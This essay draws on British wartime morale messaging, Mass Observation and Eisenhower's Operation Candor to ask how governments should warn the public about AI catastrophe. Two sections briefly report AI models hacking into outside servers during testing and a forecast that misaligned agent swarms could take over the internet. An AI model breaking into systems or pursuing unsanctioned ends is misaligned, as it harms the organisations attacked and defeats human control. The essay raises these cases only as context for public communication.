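# How governments should speak about AI catastrophe: lessons from wartime morale messaging

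## Wartime morale work and the question of AI catastrophe

Between 1939 and 1945 the British government tried to maintain civilian morale during bombing, rationing and the threat of invasion. It worked mainly through the Ministry of Information (MOI), which handled news, censorship and publicity at home. The government also paid researchers to find out how people responded to its posters, broadcasts and leaflets. Much of the researchers' writing survives, along with minutes of the meetings where officials decided what to say. Few democratic governments have left such a full record of how they talked to their own people about a danger that might kill many of them.

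In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. The heads of rival companies backed his call to slow down. Nobody can say with confidence whether he is right, but governments still have to decide what to tell the public. British officials were in a similar position in the late 1930s, before the bombing began.

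### Why Britain planned to manage morale

Planning for the Ministry of Information began in secret in October 1935 under the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated Britain's preparations for war. The planning sub-committee's file in the National Archives, *Ministry of Information*, covers 1935 and 1936. The planners drew on the propaganda of the First World War, but they expected air raids to make the next war affect civilians far more directly, and official forecasts of the casualties were very high. They concluded that government publicity would be needed to sustain morale. This was a guess about how people would behave in conditions that hardly anyone in Britain had experienced, and it shaped the ministry before there was any evidence to check it against.

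The ministry was slow to take form. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, 71 officials assembled for a week-long trial run that left appointments, offices and press relations unsettled. The MOI opened on 4 September 1939, the day after Britain declared war. On the evening of 11 September it called in the police to seize newspapers that reported the arrival of British troops in France, then cleared the same news for release later that night. Taylor Downing recounts the episode in *Information at War* (2026), his Military History Matters review of the scholarly history of that name, and adds that within weeks the ministry had become notorious for muddle. In October the government temporarily took press relations and censorship away from it and announced that it would cut the staff by a third. The MOI later recovered, and by 1944 it employed more than 7,000 people. Over the war it produced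 hundreds of posters and leaflets and about 1,800 official films.

### The people who listened

At the start of the war, the Ministry of Information (MOI) had no regular way of learning how the public responded to its publicity. Its planners had planned a division to collect public opinion, but officials dropped the trial surveys in September 1939 for fear of political criticism and closed the division a month later to reduce staff positions.

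Mary Adams, a BBC producer with scientific training, rebuilt it over the winter as Home Intelligence. She gave the new division two purposes in the Ministry of Information's *Memorandum on the Functions of Home Intelligence*, dated 22 January 1940. It would tell the publicity staff what people were thinking, so that the staff could plan campaigns and test the results, and it would assess morale. Adams argued that war made such a service more necessary by curtailing the ordinary political life through which a government hears from its public. She acknowledged that experts had not agreed on how to test attitudes, and that no one properly understood how people's words related to their thoughts and actions.

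Home Intelligence wrote a secret report every day except Sunday from 18 May 1940, then one a week from the end of September until December 1944. About 100 copies circulated in Whitehall in the autumn of 1940, a quarter of them outside the Ministry of Information (MOI). The MOI's *Weekly Report by Home Intelligence* (1940) for early October lists 24 sources and states that the list is incomplete. The sources include postal censors, chief constables, the managers of Granada cinemas and the newsagents W.H. Smith.

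So does Mass Observation, an independent research organisation founded in 1937 by the anthropologist Tom Harrisson, the poet Charles Madge and the film-maker Humphrey Jennings. Its observers listened in on conversations, watched what people did, collected diaries and carried out interviews. It worked for the MOI on and off until 1941. In *War Begins at Home*, a book published in March 1940, Mass Observation described a gulf of incomprehension between Whitehall and the mass of the public, and offered to bridge it. It therefore had an interest in reporting the gulf, though the gulf may still have been real.

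Critics called Mass Observation's methods unscientific, and Adams somewhat reluctantly agreed to check them with a more conventional survey. Arnold Plant, a professor at the London School of Economics, organised this Wartime Social Survey in 1940. Its interviewers put fixed questionnaires to people face to face and reported the answers as statistics. The Survey could count how many people had seen a poster, while Mass Observation could record how people in a queue talked about it. The Survey also worked for other departments, for instance studying attitudes to rationing for the Ministry of Food. The government kept the Survey secret until the *Daily Herald* exposed it in July 1940.

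The people trying to measure morale took some time to settle what the word meant. Stephen Taylor, a doctor who succeeded Adams in April 1941, gave the fullest answer that October in the Ministry of Information's *Home Morale and Public Opinion*. He wrote that morale is a matter of conduct, to be measured "not by what a person thinks or says ...". His evidence was that the British complained constantly while behaving well. They had accepted compulsory fire-watching (looking out for incendiary bombs), and some had asked for a higher income tax before the last budget. They grumbled most when the war was going well and less when it was going badly, so counting complaints would have misled officials in both cases.

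Taylor was writing inside the ministry, some months after the worst of the bombing, and he concluded that nothing short of extermination could defeat the British people. He sounds as though he wanted to believe this. His definition is more useful than his conclusion because it points to things an observer can check.

### A short timeline

| Date | The war | Information and morale work |
|---|---|---|
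| October 1935 to August 1939 | Europe rearms; Munich crisis in September 1938 | Secret planning for the MOI; a week's trial run during Munich |
| September 1939 | Britain declares war on 3 September | The MOI opens on 4 September |
| September 1939 to early April 1940 | The quiet months, with almost no bombing of Britain | First poster campaigns; Adams sets up Home Intelligence |
| April to September 1940 | Germany attacks Norway, then the Low Countries and France; the army escapes from Dunkirk; Britain expects invasion | Duff Cooper becomes minister in May; daily morale reports begin; the MOI campaigns against rumour |
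| September 1940 to May 1941 | The Blitz, the sustained bombing of London and other cities | Weekly reports replace daily ones |
| July 1941 | Germany has turned on the Soviet Union | Brendan Bracken becomes minister |

The Ministry of Information (MOI) had the least time to think in the summer of 1940. Its *Policy Committee* (1940) minutes for 3 June record that the Home Morale Emergency Committee had spent most of the previous week working out how to prepare the public for the loss of the British Expeditionary Force, the army in France. By then most of the force had come home through Dunkirk, and Harold Nicolson, the ministry's junior minister, told the meeting that the emergency committee would have to change its approach.

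Histories of the ministry usually treat Bracken's arrival as the dividing line. He came from newspaper publishing, had Churchill's confidence, and was the fourth minister in two years. He wanted the MOI to stop lecturing people and said he doubted it could stimulate morale at all. According to Military History Matters, campaigns under Bracken moved from telling people what they must and must not do towards trusting their good sense, often with jokes. The bombing had eased and Britain had gained an ally by the time he took over, so some of the ministry's greater success after July 1941 probably had little to do with him.

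### What AI catastrophe means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of essential services or a lasting loss of human control, whether AI systems or the people using them cause it. This definition excludes every AI incident so far, along with many things that worry people about AI, such as lost jobs, fraud and fake images.

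One route to catastrophe is misuse. A state, a criminal group or a lone attacker might use a model to design a biological weapon or to break into the computer networks that run power and water. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press explainer (Veiga, 2026), describes two disclosures by Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. In September 2026 it said it had blocked malicious uses of its models, including research that could have led to biological weapons.

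The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that nobody gave them and people cannot stop them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Veiga notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases, which makes them weaker evidence about models in ordinary use. Amodei grants that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he argues that agents that behaved as badly and were much more capable could do catastrophic harm, and that capabilities are growing fast. Someone who accepts that these incidents happened can still reject his conclusion if they think developers will fix the behaviour before models become that capable.

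Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and there is no accepted estimate of when one might happen. More than 100 independent experts guided the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out some months before the July incidents. It found early signs in current systems of some of the abilities relevant to a loss of control, but not at a level that would allow one, and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Even so, people close to the work have publicly expressed fear. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, though signing it did not commit them to a probability.

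### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). In his personal judgement, there was a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were still at Anthropic endorsed the warning in public, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

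Amodei's essay followed on Saturday 12 September. He was alarmed by the Hugging Face attack and by AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since the summer. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the responses that day. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and by evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called the direction correct but said the details needed work. All three backed a slower pace, but none of them repeats the forecast about the internet in the remarks Berkowitz quotes.

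Amodei had written of a worry that a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could manage such a takeover in six to twelve months. A day later, Berkowitz summarized this as a takeover that could come "as soon as six months from now". The summary is not false, but it omits the later date and most of the conditions, and a busy person is likelier to remember it than the original. If officials say nothing, the public is left with summaries like this one.

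Governments have more pressing reasons to speak. Amodei's plan depends on them. He asked them to make other companies accept outside evaluators with access like an employee's, as Anthropic had promised to do. He also asked them to give legal support to limits that competitors would agree among themselves, and to negotiate with authoritarian states. Legislators were already pressing US House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act, with elections 51 days away. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described a surge of public attention after Coxon's post. The Center has campaigned on this risk for years and has reason to welcome the attention, but the pressure in Congress also suggests that concern had grown.

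The warnings also came from people with money at stake, and opponents said so at once. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their warnings were a bid for regulation that would suit them or an election-season trick. Amodei concedes part of the point about adversaries, since he would not have American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones. President Trump played down the need for checks on AI that Sunday but allowed that some regulation was necessary. Members of the public cannot settle this dispute themselves, but a government can at least demand the companies' evidence and report what it finds.

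### The decisions an official faces

Anyone who has to draft or approve a public warning about AI catastrophe meets seven decisions, and the early ones limit the later.

1. Measure what people already know, fear and do. The MOI began its war without this step.
2. Judge the risk of panic, meaning headlong flight or other unreasoning behaviour that harms oneself or others. Fear and worry alone do not count. When Berkowitz writes that people are "panicked" about doom scenarios, the word describes a mood, and he reports no one running from anything.
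3. Choose the instrument. An exhortation tries to change a state of mind, as when a poster tells people to be cheerful. An explanation gives reasons, facts or instructions. A law compels, and sometimes it makes the other two unnecessary.
4. Word the message, which includes deciding how frightening to make it and how to admit that experts disagree.
5. Release bad news: how soon, in how much detail, and through whom. With AI the first people to know of an incident will often be the company whose model caused it.
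6. Answer rumour, alarm and dissent. In 1940 the authorities prosecuted some people for defeatist talk. The dissenters of 2026 include researchers who think the official line too calm and investors who think it hysterical.
7. Give instructions that a household, a hospital or a firm could carry out on the day that something goes wrong.

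## What wartime evidence can and cannot show about AI

The British government commissioned McKenna's *100 Years of Government Communication*, a history of its publicity work, for the people who now do that work. McKenna warns them against turning the past into to-do lists, because that would mean hoping for history to repeat itself. The warning applies even more to AI, since an air raid and an AI catastrophe are different kinds of danger.

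### How the war differed from the AI threat

The British public agreed on who the enemy was. In late September 1939, Gallup asked whether the country should fight on until Hitler went, and 89% said yes. *Half the Battle* (Mackay, 2002), a study of civilian morale, reports that anti-war parties put up fifteen by-election candidates in the period to May 1941 and won no seats. The Ministry of Information could therefore assume that people supported the war. Wartime messages that relied on a shared enemy are poor models for warning about AI catastrophe, because a government must first persuade people that the danger is real, while experts dispute it and nobody can supply an agreed probability.

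Governments today want AI for economic growth, defence and public services, and they would also have to warn the public about it. Churchill's government was not suspected of wanting the air raids it warned about. Listeners may suspect a reassuring minister of protecting an investment, or ask an alarmed one why the government keeps buying AI. But wartime officials were not always truthful even without this conflict of interest. Their reports on the Norway campaign of April 1940 stayed optimistic almost until the Allies abandoned it, and Mackay finds that people afterwards had less confidence in official information, the press and the BBC. Governments speaking about AI would have the same temptation to make bad news sound better, as well as a conflict of interest.

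The MOI also had far fewer competitors. It had ultimate oversight of the BBC's domestic service, although McKenna notes that the BBC in theory chose and presented its own news. The state still had no monopoly, since by January 1940 one adult in six regularly listened to Radio Hamburg, which broadcast German propaganda in English, though this apparently did not affect what they thought or did. An official statement about AI competes immediately with company executives, departing researchers, investors and anyone with an account on X. Wartime figures for how many people a message reached are therefore a poor guide to how many one would reach now.

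Much of what the government asked of civilians was legally enforceable. Billeting officers could place evacuees in the homes of unwilling owners. A Mass Observation diarist described a war widow in Yorkshire who was fined for refusing evacuees, though she needed the room for paying boarders. Householders who kept showing a light during the blackout could expect a summons. Nobody can therefore say how many people drew their curtains because of a leaflet and how many because of the air raid warden. Citizens have almost no legal duties concerning AI catastrophe, so a public warning would have to rely on persuasion.

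Some of the strongest public responses of 1940 were voluntary, but people were answering specific requests. On 14 May the war secretary, Anthony Eden, asked for men to join a new local defence force. More than 250,000 offered within a day, and the force had 500,000 members by the end of June. People handed over aluminium pans for aircraft production and by April 1941 had given more than £13 million to funds that priced a Spitfire fighter at £5,000. Individuals have few comparable tasks in preventing an AI catastrophe, because the work happens mostly in laboratories, data centres and ministries that few people enter. An official who adopts the tone of 1940 without giving people something to do is asking them only to feel something.

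### Warned of an attack that had not come

The first months of the war may be a better match for AI than the Blitz. From September 1939 to April 1940 Britain had, in the words of the MOI's Harold Nicolson, "all the apparatus of war without war conditions". The government had predicted devastating air raids, sent children to the country and darkened the streets, but no raids came.

People began to act as if the warning no longer applied. Almost half the evacuees went home. By February 1940 only 5 or 6% of Londoners were still carrying their gas masks. Some people jeered at civil defence workers, three-quarters of whom were unpaid, and some newspapers suggested that the service was a way to avoid conscription. When the government cut the number of paid workers, the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, worried that the public would think the government was admitting it had exaggerated the risk.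 He complained to the Cabinet that people were discounting heavy air attack "merely because no such attack has yet been delivered".

Officials who warn about AI could soon have Anderson's problem. Amodei worried that AI agents might become capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months. If no takeover has happened by September 2027, many people will decide that the warning was false, even though it concerned what agents might be able to do, and a takeover could still happen later.

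The gas masks make it hard to draw a moral from this. Mass Observation took it as a sign of apathy that people left their masks at home. Bombers did come in September 1940, but they never dropped gas, so the Londoners who had stopped carrying masks came to no harm as a result. Neither officials nor the people who ignored their advice could have known in February which precautions would prove necessary.

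The parallel between wartime warnings and warnings about AI is doubtful for two reasons. First, Britain was already at war. By December 1939, one million people had joined the forces and the navy was fighting. Second, the restrictions that came with the warnings wore people down more than the warnings did. Mass Observation found that people complained most about the blackout, followed by prices, food and transport. In a Gallup poll, 18% of adults reported some injury in the dark during the first winter. Mackay concludes that the precautions against bombing hurt morale more than fear of bombs did. Warnings about AI come with no blackout, so the weariness of 1940 does not show that people tire of being warned.

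People in 1940 could also compare the war with an earlier one. That February, Mass Observation asked its volunteers how far childhood impressions coloured their opinions of the present war. *The Memory of the Great War and Morale during Britain's Phoney War* (Morley, 2019) analyses 239 replies. Almost two-thirds brought up the First World War, which the question had not mentioned, and a third said it had influenced them. Volunteers old enough to remember that war mostly relied on their own experience, while those born later used family stories, books and films. Two of the younger volunteers drew opposite lessons from much the same kind of illustrated history. The volunteers were better educated than most of the population, so the proportions may not hold for everyone. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so everyone is in the position of the younger volunteers. A warning about one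 will mean different things to people depending on what they have read or watched.

Historians disagree about whether the public was apathetic in early 1940. Mass Observation said it was, and expected a growing split between people who wanted to get on with the war and those who wanted to stop it. Gallup's polls were less alarming. In February perhaps 10% favoured stopping the war. About 29% would have approved of peace talks, nearly double the share in September, but twice that many disapproved, and approval fell to 25% in March. Morley thinks Mass Observation was too gloomy. In his view, most people had regretfully resigned themselves to a war they had not wanted, and some wished it away because they had begun to grasp how terrible it would be. Officials who meet apparent indifference to AI risk should consider that some of it may be dread.

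The waiting months are still the better comparison for drafting a warning now, because they were the only part of the war in which the British government asked people to prepare for a catastrophe at home without current evidence of one. The Blitz is relevant to telling people what to do once something has gone badly wrong.

### Why the archive cannot prove that a message worked

At the end of June 1940, Mass Observation counted 2.33 pessimists for every optimist. By the middle of July, when the flow of bad news had paused, the ratio had fallen to 0.26. A poster campaign launched on 1 July would have seemed very successful, even if it had no effect.

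The MOI could not separate the effect of a poster from the effect of the news because it had no control group, meaning a set of similar towns where it did not put the poster up. Peacetime publicity had the same problem. The Empire Marketing Board, a publicity agency that urged British shoppers to buy imperial produce, could point out that imports of Empire butter rose by 50% between 1929 and 1932 while butter consumption as a whole rose by 9%. McKenna considers many of the board's figures untestable, largely because world prices were changing at the same time.

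Britain is also a single case, and it won. Everything the MOI did came before the victory, including the campaigns that irritated people, so the victory is not evidence that any particular campaign helped. If Germany had invaded successfully, historians might now search the same posters for the causes of defeat. Clive Ponting, a sharp critic of the heroic account of 1940, argued that people carried on because they had no alternative. Mackay objects that Ponting picked his evidence to suit his case, which seems fair, but if people did have no alternative, they would have carried on regardless of the posters.

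The organisations that kept the records also had an interest in what they reported. Mass Observation was short of money and hoped the MOI would pay it to study morale, so it had reason to describe morale as fragile and in need of constant watching. Morley quotes the historian Daniel Todman, who called its first wartime book "also a job application". Home Intelligence, the MOI's own reporting division, had a milder version of the same incentive. On 18 May 1940 it reported that public morale was at a low ebb, four days after Eden's appeal had begun to bring in hundreds of thousands of volunteers. Because this bias probably led both bodies to overstate trouble, their reports of trouble need a second source, and their reports that people were coping deserve somewhat more trust.

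Some findings hold up despite these problems because they make no claim about what caused morale to rise or fall. If most people interviewed about a campaign have never heard of it, the campaign did not reach them, whatever else was happening in the war. If readers take a slogan to mean sacrifice by the many for the benefit of the few, as critics did with one poster of 1939, its wording failed with those readers. Polls can also show that politicians misjudged public opinion. In October 1939 the Cabinet discussed limited food rationing, and Churchill, then in charge of the navy, argued that it could damage morale. The opponents of rationing prevailed, but in November Gallup found 60% of the public in favour. The poll shows that the opponents had misread what people would accept, though it does not prove that rationing raised morale when it came.

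The wartime evidence does not support claims that a message kept morale high or calmed a frightened town. Claims that a message did damage are a little stronger when the people affected explained why. After the defeat in Norway, people said they had been misled. This is some evidence that the reporting did harm, although the defeat would probably have shaken their trust in the government however it was reported.

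Officials can learn more from the MOI's failures than from its successes. A message has to reach people, make sense to them and be believable before it can change what they do, and an interviewer can find out which of those steps failed. Even when every step seems to have gone well, the message may not have affected what people did.

### Operation Candor, 1953

The 1953 American debate over nuclear weapons is closer to the AI case. The danger lay in the future and was highly technical, and the government that proposed to warn the public was building the weapons itself.

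In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of five consultants on disarmament under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. In a secret report that reached the department in January 1953, the panel concluded that the Soviet Union would at some point have enough bombs to destroy American civilisation, however many more the United States had. It thought neither the government nor the public had taken this in, and it urged officials to be more open. "The present danger is not of hysteria but of complacency," the panel wrote, in a passage quoted in Chernus's *Candor And Korea*, a chapter on President Eisenhower's cold war rhetoric.

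Oppenheimer made the argument in public that July in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953). He wanted the government to publish the probable effects of its weapons, roughly how many it had, the changes likely over the next few years and its general estimate of Soviet strength. Secrecy rules still prevented him from giving these figures himself, so he offered only a personal guess that the Soviet Union was about four years behind. He argued that responsible people will not form an opinion on a subject if they believe somebody else knows the truth and they do not. He thought secrecy also harmed the thinking of insiders, and cited an air defence officer who had said in a serious discussion that American policy was to protect the bomber force and not really the country. Oppenheimer blamed such follies on the lack of anyone to talk to.

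Oppenheimer took up two objections to publication. The first was that it would help the enemy, and he replied that the enemy could already work out the basic facts from published material. The second was that the public might despair, or might too readily accept a preventive war. He answered that the worst danger would last "until we have looked this tiger in the eye", since a country that had not looked might back into it. He offered a judgement about democracy but no evidence about how people would react, which gave a reader who expected panic little reason to change their mind.

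Eisenhower, who had just taken office, liked the recommendation, and his National Security Council took it up as Operation Candor. As it passed through the administration, its purpose shifted from explanation towards exhortation. A council committee recommended candour partly because it would "secure support of the American people for necessary governmental actions". Officials wanted the public to be afraid enough to support military spending, but not so afraid that they would demand too much of it. James Lambie, who headed the project, called candidness "a mere tool" and thought the operation was meant largely to inspire.

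Chernus is a critic of Eisenhower, but the officials' own memoranda support him on this point. Eisenhower's motives were probably mixed. When the treasury secretary, George Humphrey, objected to giving people grim facts before the government could say what it would do about an atomic attack, Eisenhower answered that a free government needs a well-informed public. *Operation Candor*, a September 1953 press report in the CIA's files, traces the project to his belief that Americans often opposed necessary programmes because they did not fully understand them. He may well have believed in informing people and also assumed that informed people would agree with him.

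The Eisenhower administration planned Operation Candor as a series of radio and television talks by the president and senior officials. According to *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, an account of a July 1953 council meeting, presidential assistant C.D. Jackson was to prepare a speech for Eisenhower. Eisenhower had told the council to emphasize vigilance and sobriety, not panic. In Chernus's reading, he could not describe a lasting peril without also offering some reassurance. The administration dropped the series, and on 8 December 1953 Eisenhower gave the "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations instead. He spoke of atomic warfare but offered international cooperation on civil uses of nuclear technology. The speech led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

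The public never heard the planned talks, so nobody learned whether frankness on that scale would have produced despair, support or indifference. Humphrey had pointed out how hard it is to describe a danger without a remedy. An official drafting a warning about AI will face the same difficulty and will have less information to disclose. In 1953 the government held the secret figures and could have released them whenever it chose, whereas much of the comparable evidence about frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it.

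## Finding out what the public thinks and fears

Eisenhower's officials and Oppenheimer had to guess how Americans would take grim facts about the bomb. A government can rely less on guesswork if it asks people questions, listens to them and watches what they do, before and after it issues a warning. British officials tried all three methods between 1939 and 1941, and then wrote down what was wrong with them.

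### How Mass Observation worked

The founders of Mass Observation distrusted the press. British newspapers censored themselves during the abdication crisis of 1936, and the founders concluded that the country's rulers and its people knew very little about each other. According to Jeffery's (1978) history of the organisation, one founder, Tom Harrisson, was a well-known ornithologist before he began studying people. Birdwatching had accustomed him to staying out of sight, and he had run a bird survey with 1,000 observers across the country.

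Mass Observation's observers wrote down remarks they overheard in streets, shops and pubs, noting the speaker's sex, apparent age and apparent class. They also counted things such as how many passers-by carried a gas mask or seemed to look at a poster. In February 1940 observers listed the posters on show in Fulham and the West End of London. Without such a list, nobody could tell whether people had ignored a poster or had never had the chance to see it.

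The catalogue of the Mass-Observation Archive's *Posters 1939-47* lists two kinds of interview that observers held, "directs" and "indirects". Observers asked questions openly in direct interviews, while in indirect ones they brought up the topic in what seemed to be ordinary conversation, so the other person did not know it was an interview. When the MOI asked for a study of a gas-mask poster in the summer of 1941, observers in London and Worcester combined direct interviews with observation.

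Volunteers around the country supplied the rest. They kept diaries and wrote answers to open questions. In February 1940, for example, they wrote about how childhood impressions influenced their view of the war. A diary could record one person's mood over months, which a street interview could not, but the diarists were self-selected.

Dibley and Kelly's *Morale and Mass Observation* describes how Mass Observation distinguished public opinion, which people will give to a stranger, from private opinion, which they may keep to themselves. Mass Observation held that only private opinion revealed the state of morale. This theory suited the organisation because it discredited rival pollsters. But in 1941 Mass Observation also drew a useful warning from it. By proclaiming that morale was first-rate, admirals, mayors and ministers were making it harder for people to admit that they felt depressed.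 A government that praises the public for staying calm will probably get calmer answers in its next survey, even if people feel no calmer.

### How Home Intelligence combined its sources

Home Intelligence relied heavily on reports from Mass Observation, which Mary Adams told the Treasury had become essential. But she always had other material to compare them with. Besides the postal censors, the chief constables and the Wartime Social Survey, thirteen regional information officers sent her what they and their local contacts had heard, and the BBC's listener research unit sent its findings about audiences.

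In early October 1940 the division tried a new layout for its weekly report. It gave statements a number identifying their source and each topic a count of how often it had come up. More than 100 reports went into that week's summary, and the postal censors' contribution drew on over 120,000 letters. The compilers warned readers that the counts were meaningful only in relation to the source.

That week the sources disagreed about the public's reaction to Dakar, a port in French West Africa that British and Free French forces had just failed to take. Regional officers and local committees reported that people were furious. The committee in Bury, Lancashire, telegraphed that people were "very much rattled and disgusted". But the postal censors had found almost no mention of Dakar, bookstall staff had heard customers discuss it only twice, and Mass Observation reported that most people knew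 it only as somewhere in Africa. Londoners were preoccupied with the bombing. The compilers at the Ministry of Information concluded that there was "not one public opinion but several".

The same sources also differed on revenge. Calls to bomb Germany in reprisal were the third most common subject at the bookstalls and featured strongly in the letters, but the regional officers recorded little of this. The officers and committees seem to have heard mainly from people who were used to being heard. An official today who judges feeling about AI from consultation replies, letters to ministers and posts on X will hear from a similarly narrow section of the public, as the Bury committee did.

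Combining methods worked best on practical questions. Mass Observation and the Survey both studied how Londoners slept during the raids. The share who got no sleep fell from 31% on 12 September to 3% on 3 October, but in Shoreditch, a poor district, half the people were still getting less than four hours. Feeling safe and having a proper bed mattered about equally. People were also giving the best sleeping places to women and children, which left many men who had to work the next day sitting or standing all night. The researchers would not have learned this from a general question about morale, and shelter wardens could act on it.

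### What was wrong with the methods

In 1941 Mass Observation completed "Change" No. 2, a study of government publicity, for the Advertising Service Guild. Home Intelligence reviewed it for the Ministry of Information's planners late that year. The Ministry's review, a secret paper titled *Home Front Propaganda*, ends with a critique of Mass Observation's methods.

The critique begins with the 972 interviews that Mass Observation carried out for the study, 324 each in London, Worcester and a group of Kentish villages. Home Intelligence complained that Mass Observation's samples were usually small and that experts had doubts about how it chose them. The choice of people was the more serious fault, because the sample included no one from Scotland, Wales or the north of England. More interviews in the same three places would have left the same gaps. A random sample of 972 adults from the whole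 country would usually have given percentages within about three points of the truth, which is close to the accuracy of a good poll today.

Overheard talk had a different weakness, which was that people rarely discuss what a researcher wants to know about. Observers heard family gossip, details of illnesses and forecasts of the weather, but almost never an opinion about an MOI poster. Even when the subject came up, the speaker might be hiding a feeling or putting on a show for the listener. An observer could start a conversation about it, but then every remark the observer made might influence the answers. Home Intelligence accepted that a free-ranging interview can reveal a great deal about one person, as it does in a courtroom or a doctor's surgery, but nobody would assume that 100 witnesses or patients were typical of the nation.

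Home Intelligence also thought it dangerous to infer morale from behaviour such as carrying a gas mask.

These criticisms are sound, but the critic was not neutral. The Survey was the MOI's own alternative to Mass Observation, whose work for the ministry ended that November. Commercial surveys of the period also involved guesswork. According to Jeffery, market research interviewers judged a family's class by the number of servants and the look of the house and children. Home Intelligence also conceded that Mass Observation's interpretations were sometimes extremely valuable.

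Home Intelligence proposed using both methods. Regional officers would talk to people and list everything that might stop them from doing what the government asked. The Survey would then put fixed questions to a proper sample to find out how common each obstacle was. Home Intelligence expected all of the work to take less than three weeks.

### The gas masks

The government had issued 38 million gas masks in the autumn of 1938 and wanted to know whether people were carrying them. According to estimates in *Air raids and the crowd* (Jones, 2016), about 75% of people carried their masks when war broke out. The estimated share had fallen to 5% by the spring of 1940, then rose to 30% for a time after the defeat in France and the evacuation from Dunkirk.

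Observers drew conflicting conclusions from how many people carried gas masks. When people left their masks at home in early 1940, Mass Observation blamed apathy. In January 1941, Home Office intelligence officers found that few people in Liverpool carried masks and took this as a sign of high morale and confidence. Also in 1941, Mass Observation wrote that the absence of masks was on the whole a sign of good morale, but could equally indicate bad morale, since people were neglecting to protect themselves. The rise in mask-carrying after Dunkirk is just as ambiguous, because people would have carried masks whether they were frightened or prudent.

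The count was still a fair measure of how many people were ready for a gas attack, which was why the surveys of mask-carrying were commissioned. Problems arose when officials used it to judge what people felt.

In the summer of 1941 the government put up a poster telling people always to carry their gas masks, but no more people carried them. Home Intelligence could explain why, because it had material on what people thought as well as what they did. People had judged the risk for themselves. They believed that German aircraft were busy in Russia, and had noticed that heavy British raids on Germany were bringing no reprisals. They also assumed that the government would order them to carry masks if gas became a real danger. Counting masks in the street could not have revealed this reasoning.

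### Why people grumbled when the war went well

In October 1941, Stephen Taylor defined public opinion as the combined result of the private opinions that people express. He defined it separately from morale, which he measured by what people do. He added that opposite opinions do not cancel out. If half a town is furious and the other half is content, the average is a mild opinion that nobody in the town holds.

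One likely reason people complained most when the war was going well is that, once the danger eased, they thought more about queues and shortages. In his review for the Ministry of Information, Taylor held that personal experience shaped British opinion more than anything else. He gave the example of income tax, which regular taxpayers complained about much less once it came out of their wages before they saw the money.

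The other reason is shame. In the autumn of 1940, Aberdeen was suffering more from air raids than any other Scottish city. A report from Scotland said people there seemed to think it wrong to complain when London had it so much worse.

The same may happen with complaints about AI. If people complain less about chatbots and data centres in the week after a serious AI incident, they may be worrying about something worse. Officials could easily mistake the drop in complaints for a sign that people feel reassured.

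### Cooper's Snoopers

Finding out what people think can also damage their trust. In late July 1940, newspapers discovered the Wartime Social Survey and attacked it as official prying. They called its interviewers "Cooper's Snoopers", after the minister of information, Duff Cooper, who had to defend the Survey in the House of Commons.

The survey was very badly timed, because the government had just brought in measures against "dangerous talk" and courts were punishing people for defeatist remarks. A householder who learned that the woman at the door worked for the government had some reason to wonder where the answers would go. Such suspicion makes a survey unpopular, and it also makes the results useless, because people who suspect that an honest answer might be held against them will give a cheerful one.

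Newspapers also had a motive for the attack, since they regarded speaking for the public as their own job. Taylor later complained that reporters exaggerated public indignation to get a good story, and sometimes passed off their own indignation as the public's. He was hardly impartial, but he may have been right that the newspapers minded more than the householders did. Secrecy made the affair worse. The Survey had been asking harmless questions about subjects such as rationing, and if the ministry had announced the Survey at the start, the newspapers would have had a much duller story.

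The British government has run a tracker survey of public attitudes to data and AI since 2021, and it is right to publish the results. A government that quietly collected people's posts about AI to gauge their mood would be closer to the wartime censors who read private letters, and could expect the treatment Cooper got.

### What polls find about AI

Several American pollsters now recruit their samples at random, which Mass Observation did not do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after the warnings from Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei. Of those who answered, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%)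 thought it was developing too quickly.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. A public warning that dealt only with AI agents acting on their own would leave out the threat that worries most people more.

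Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that asked different questions. In each one, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. He left out polls that let respondents sign themselves up. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

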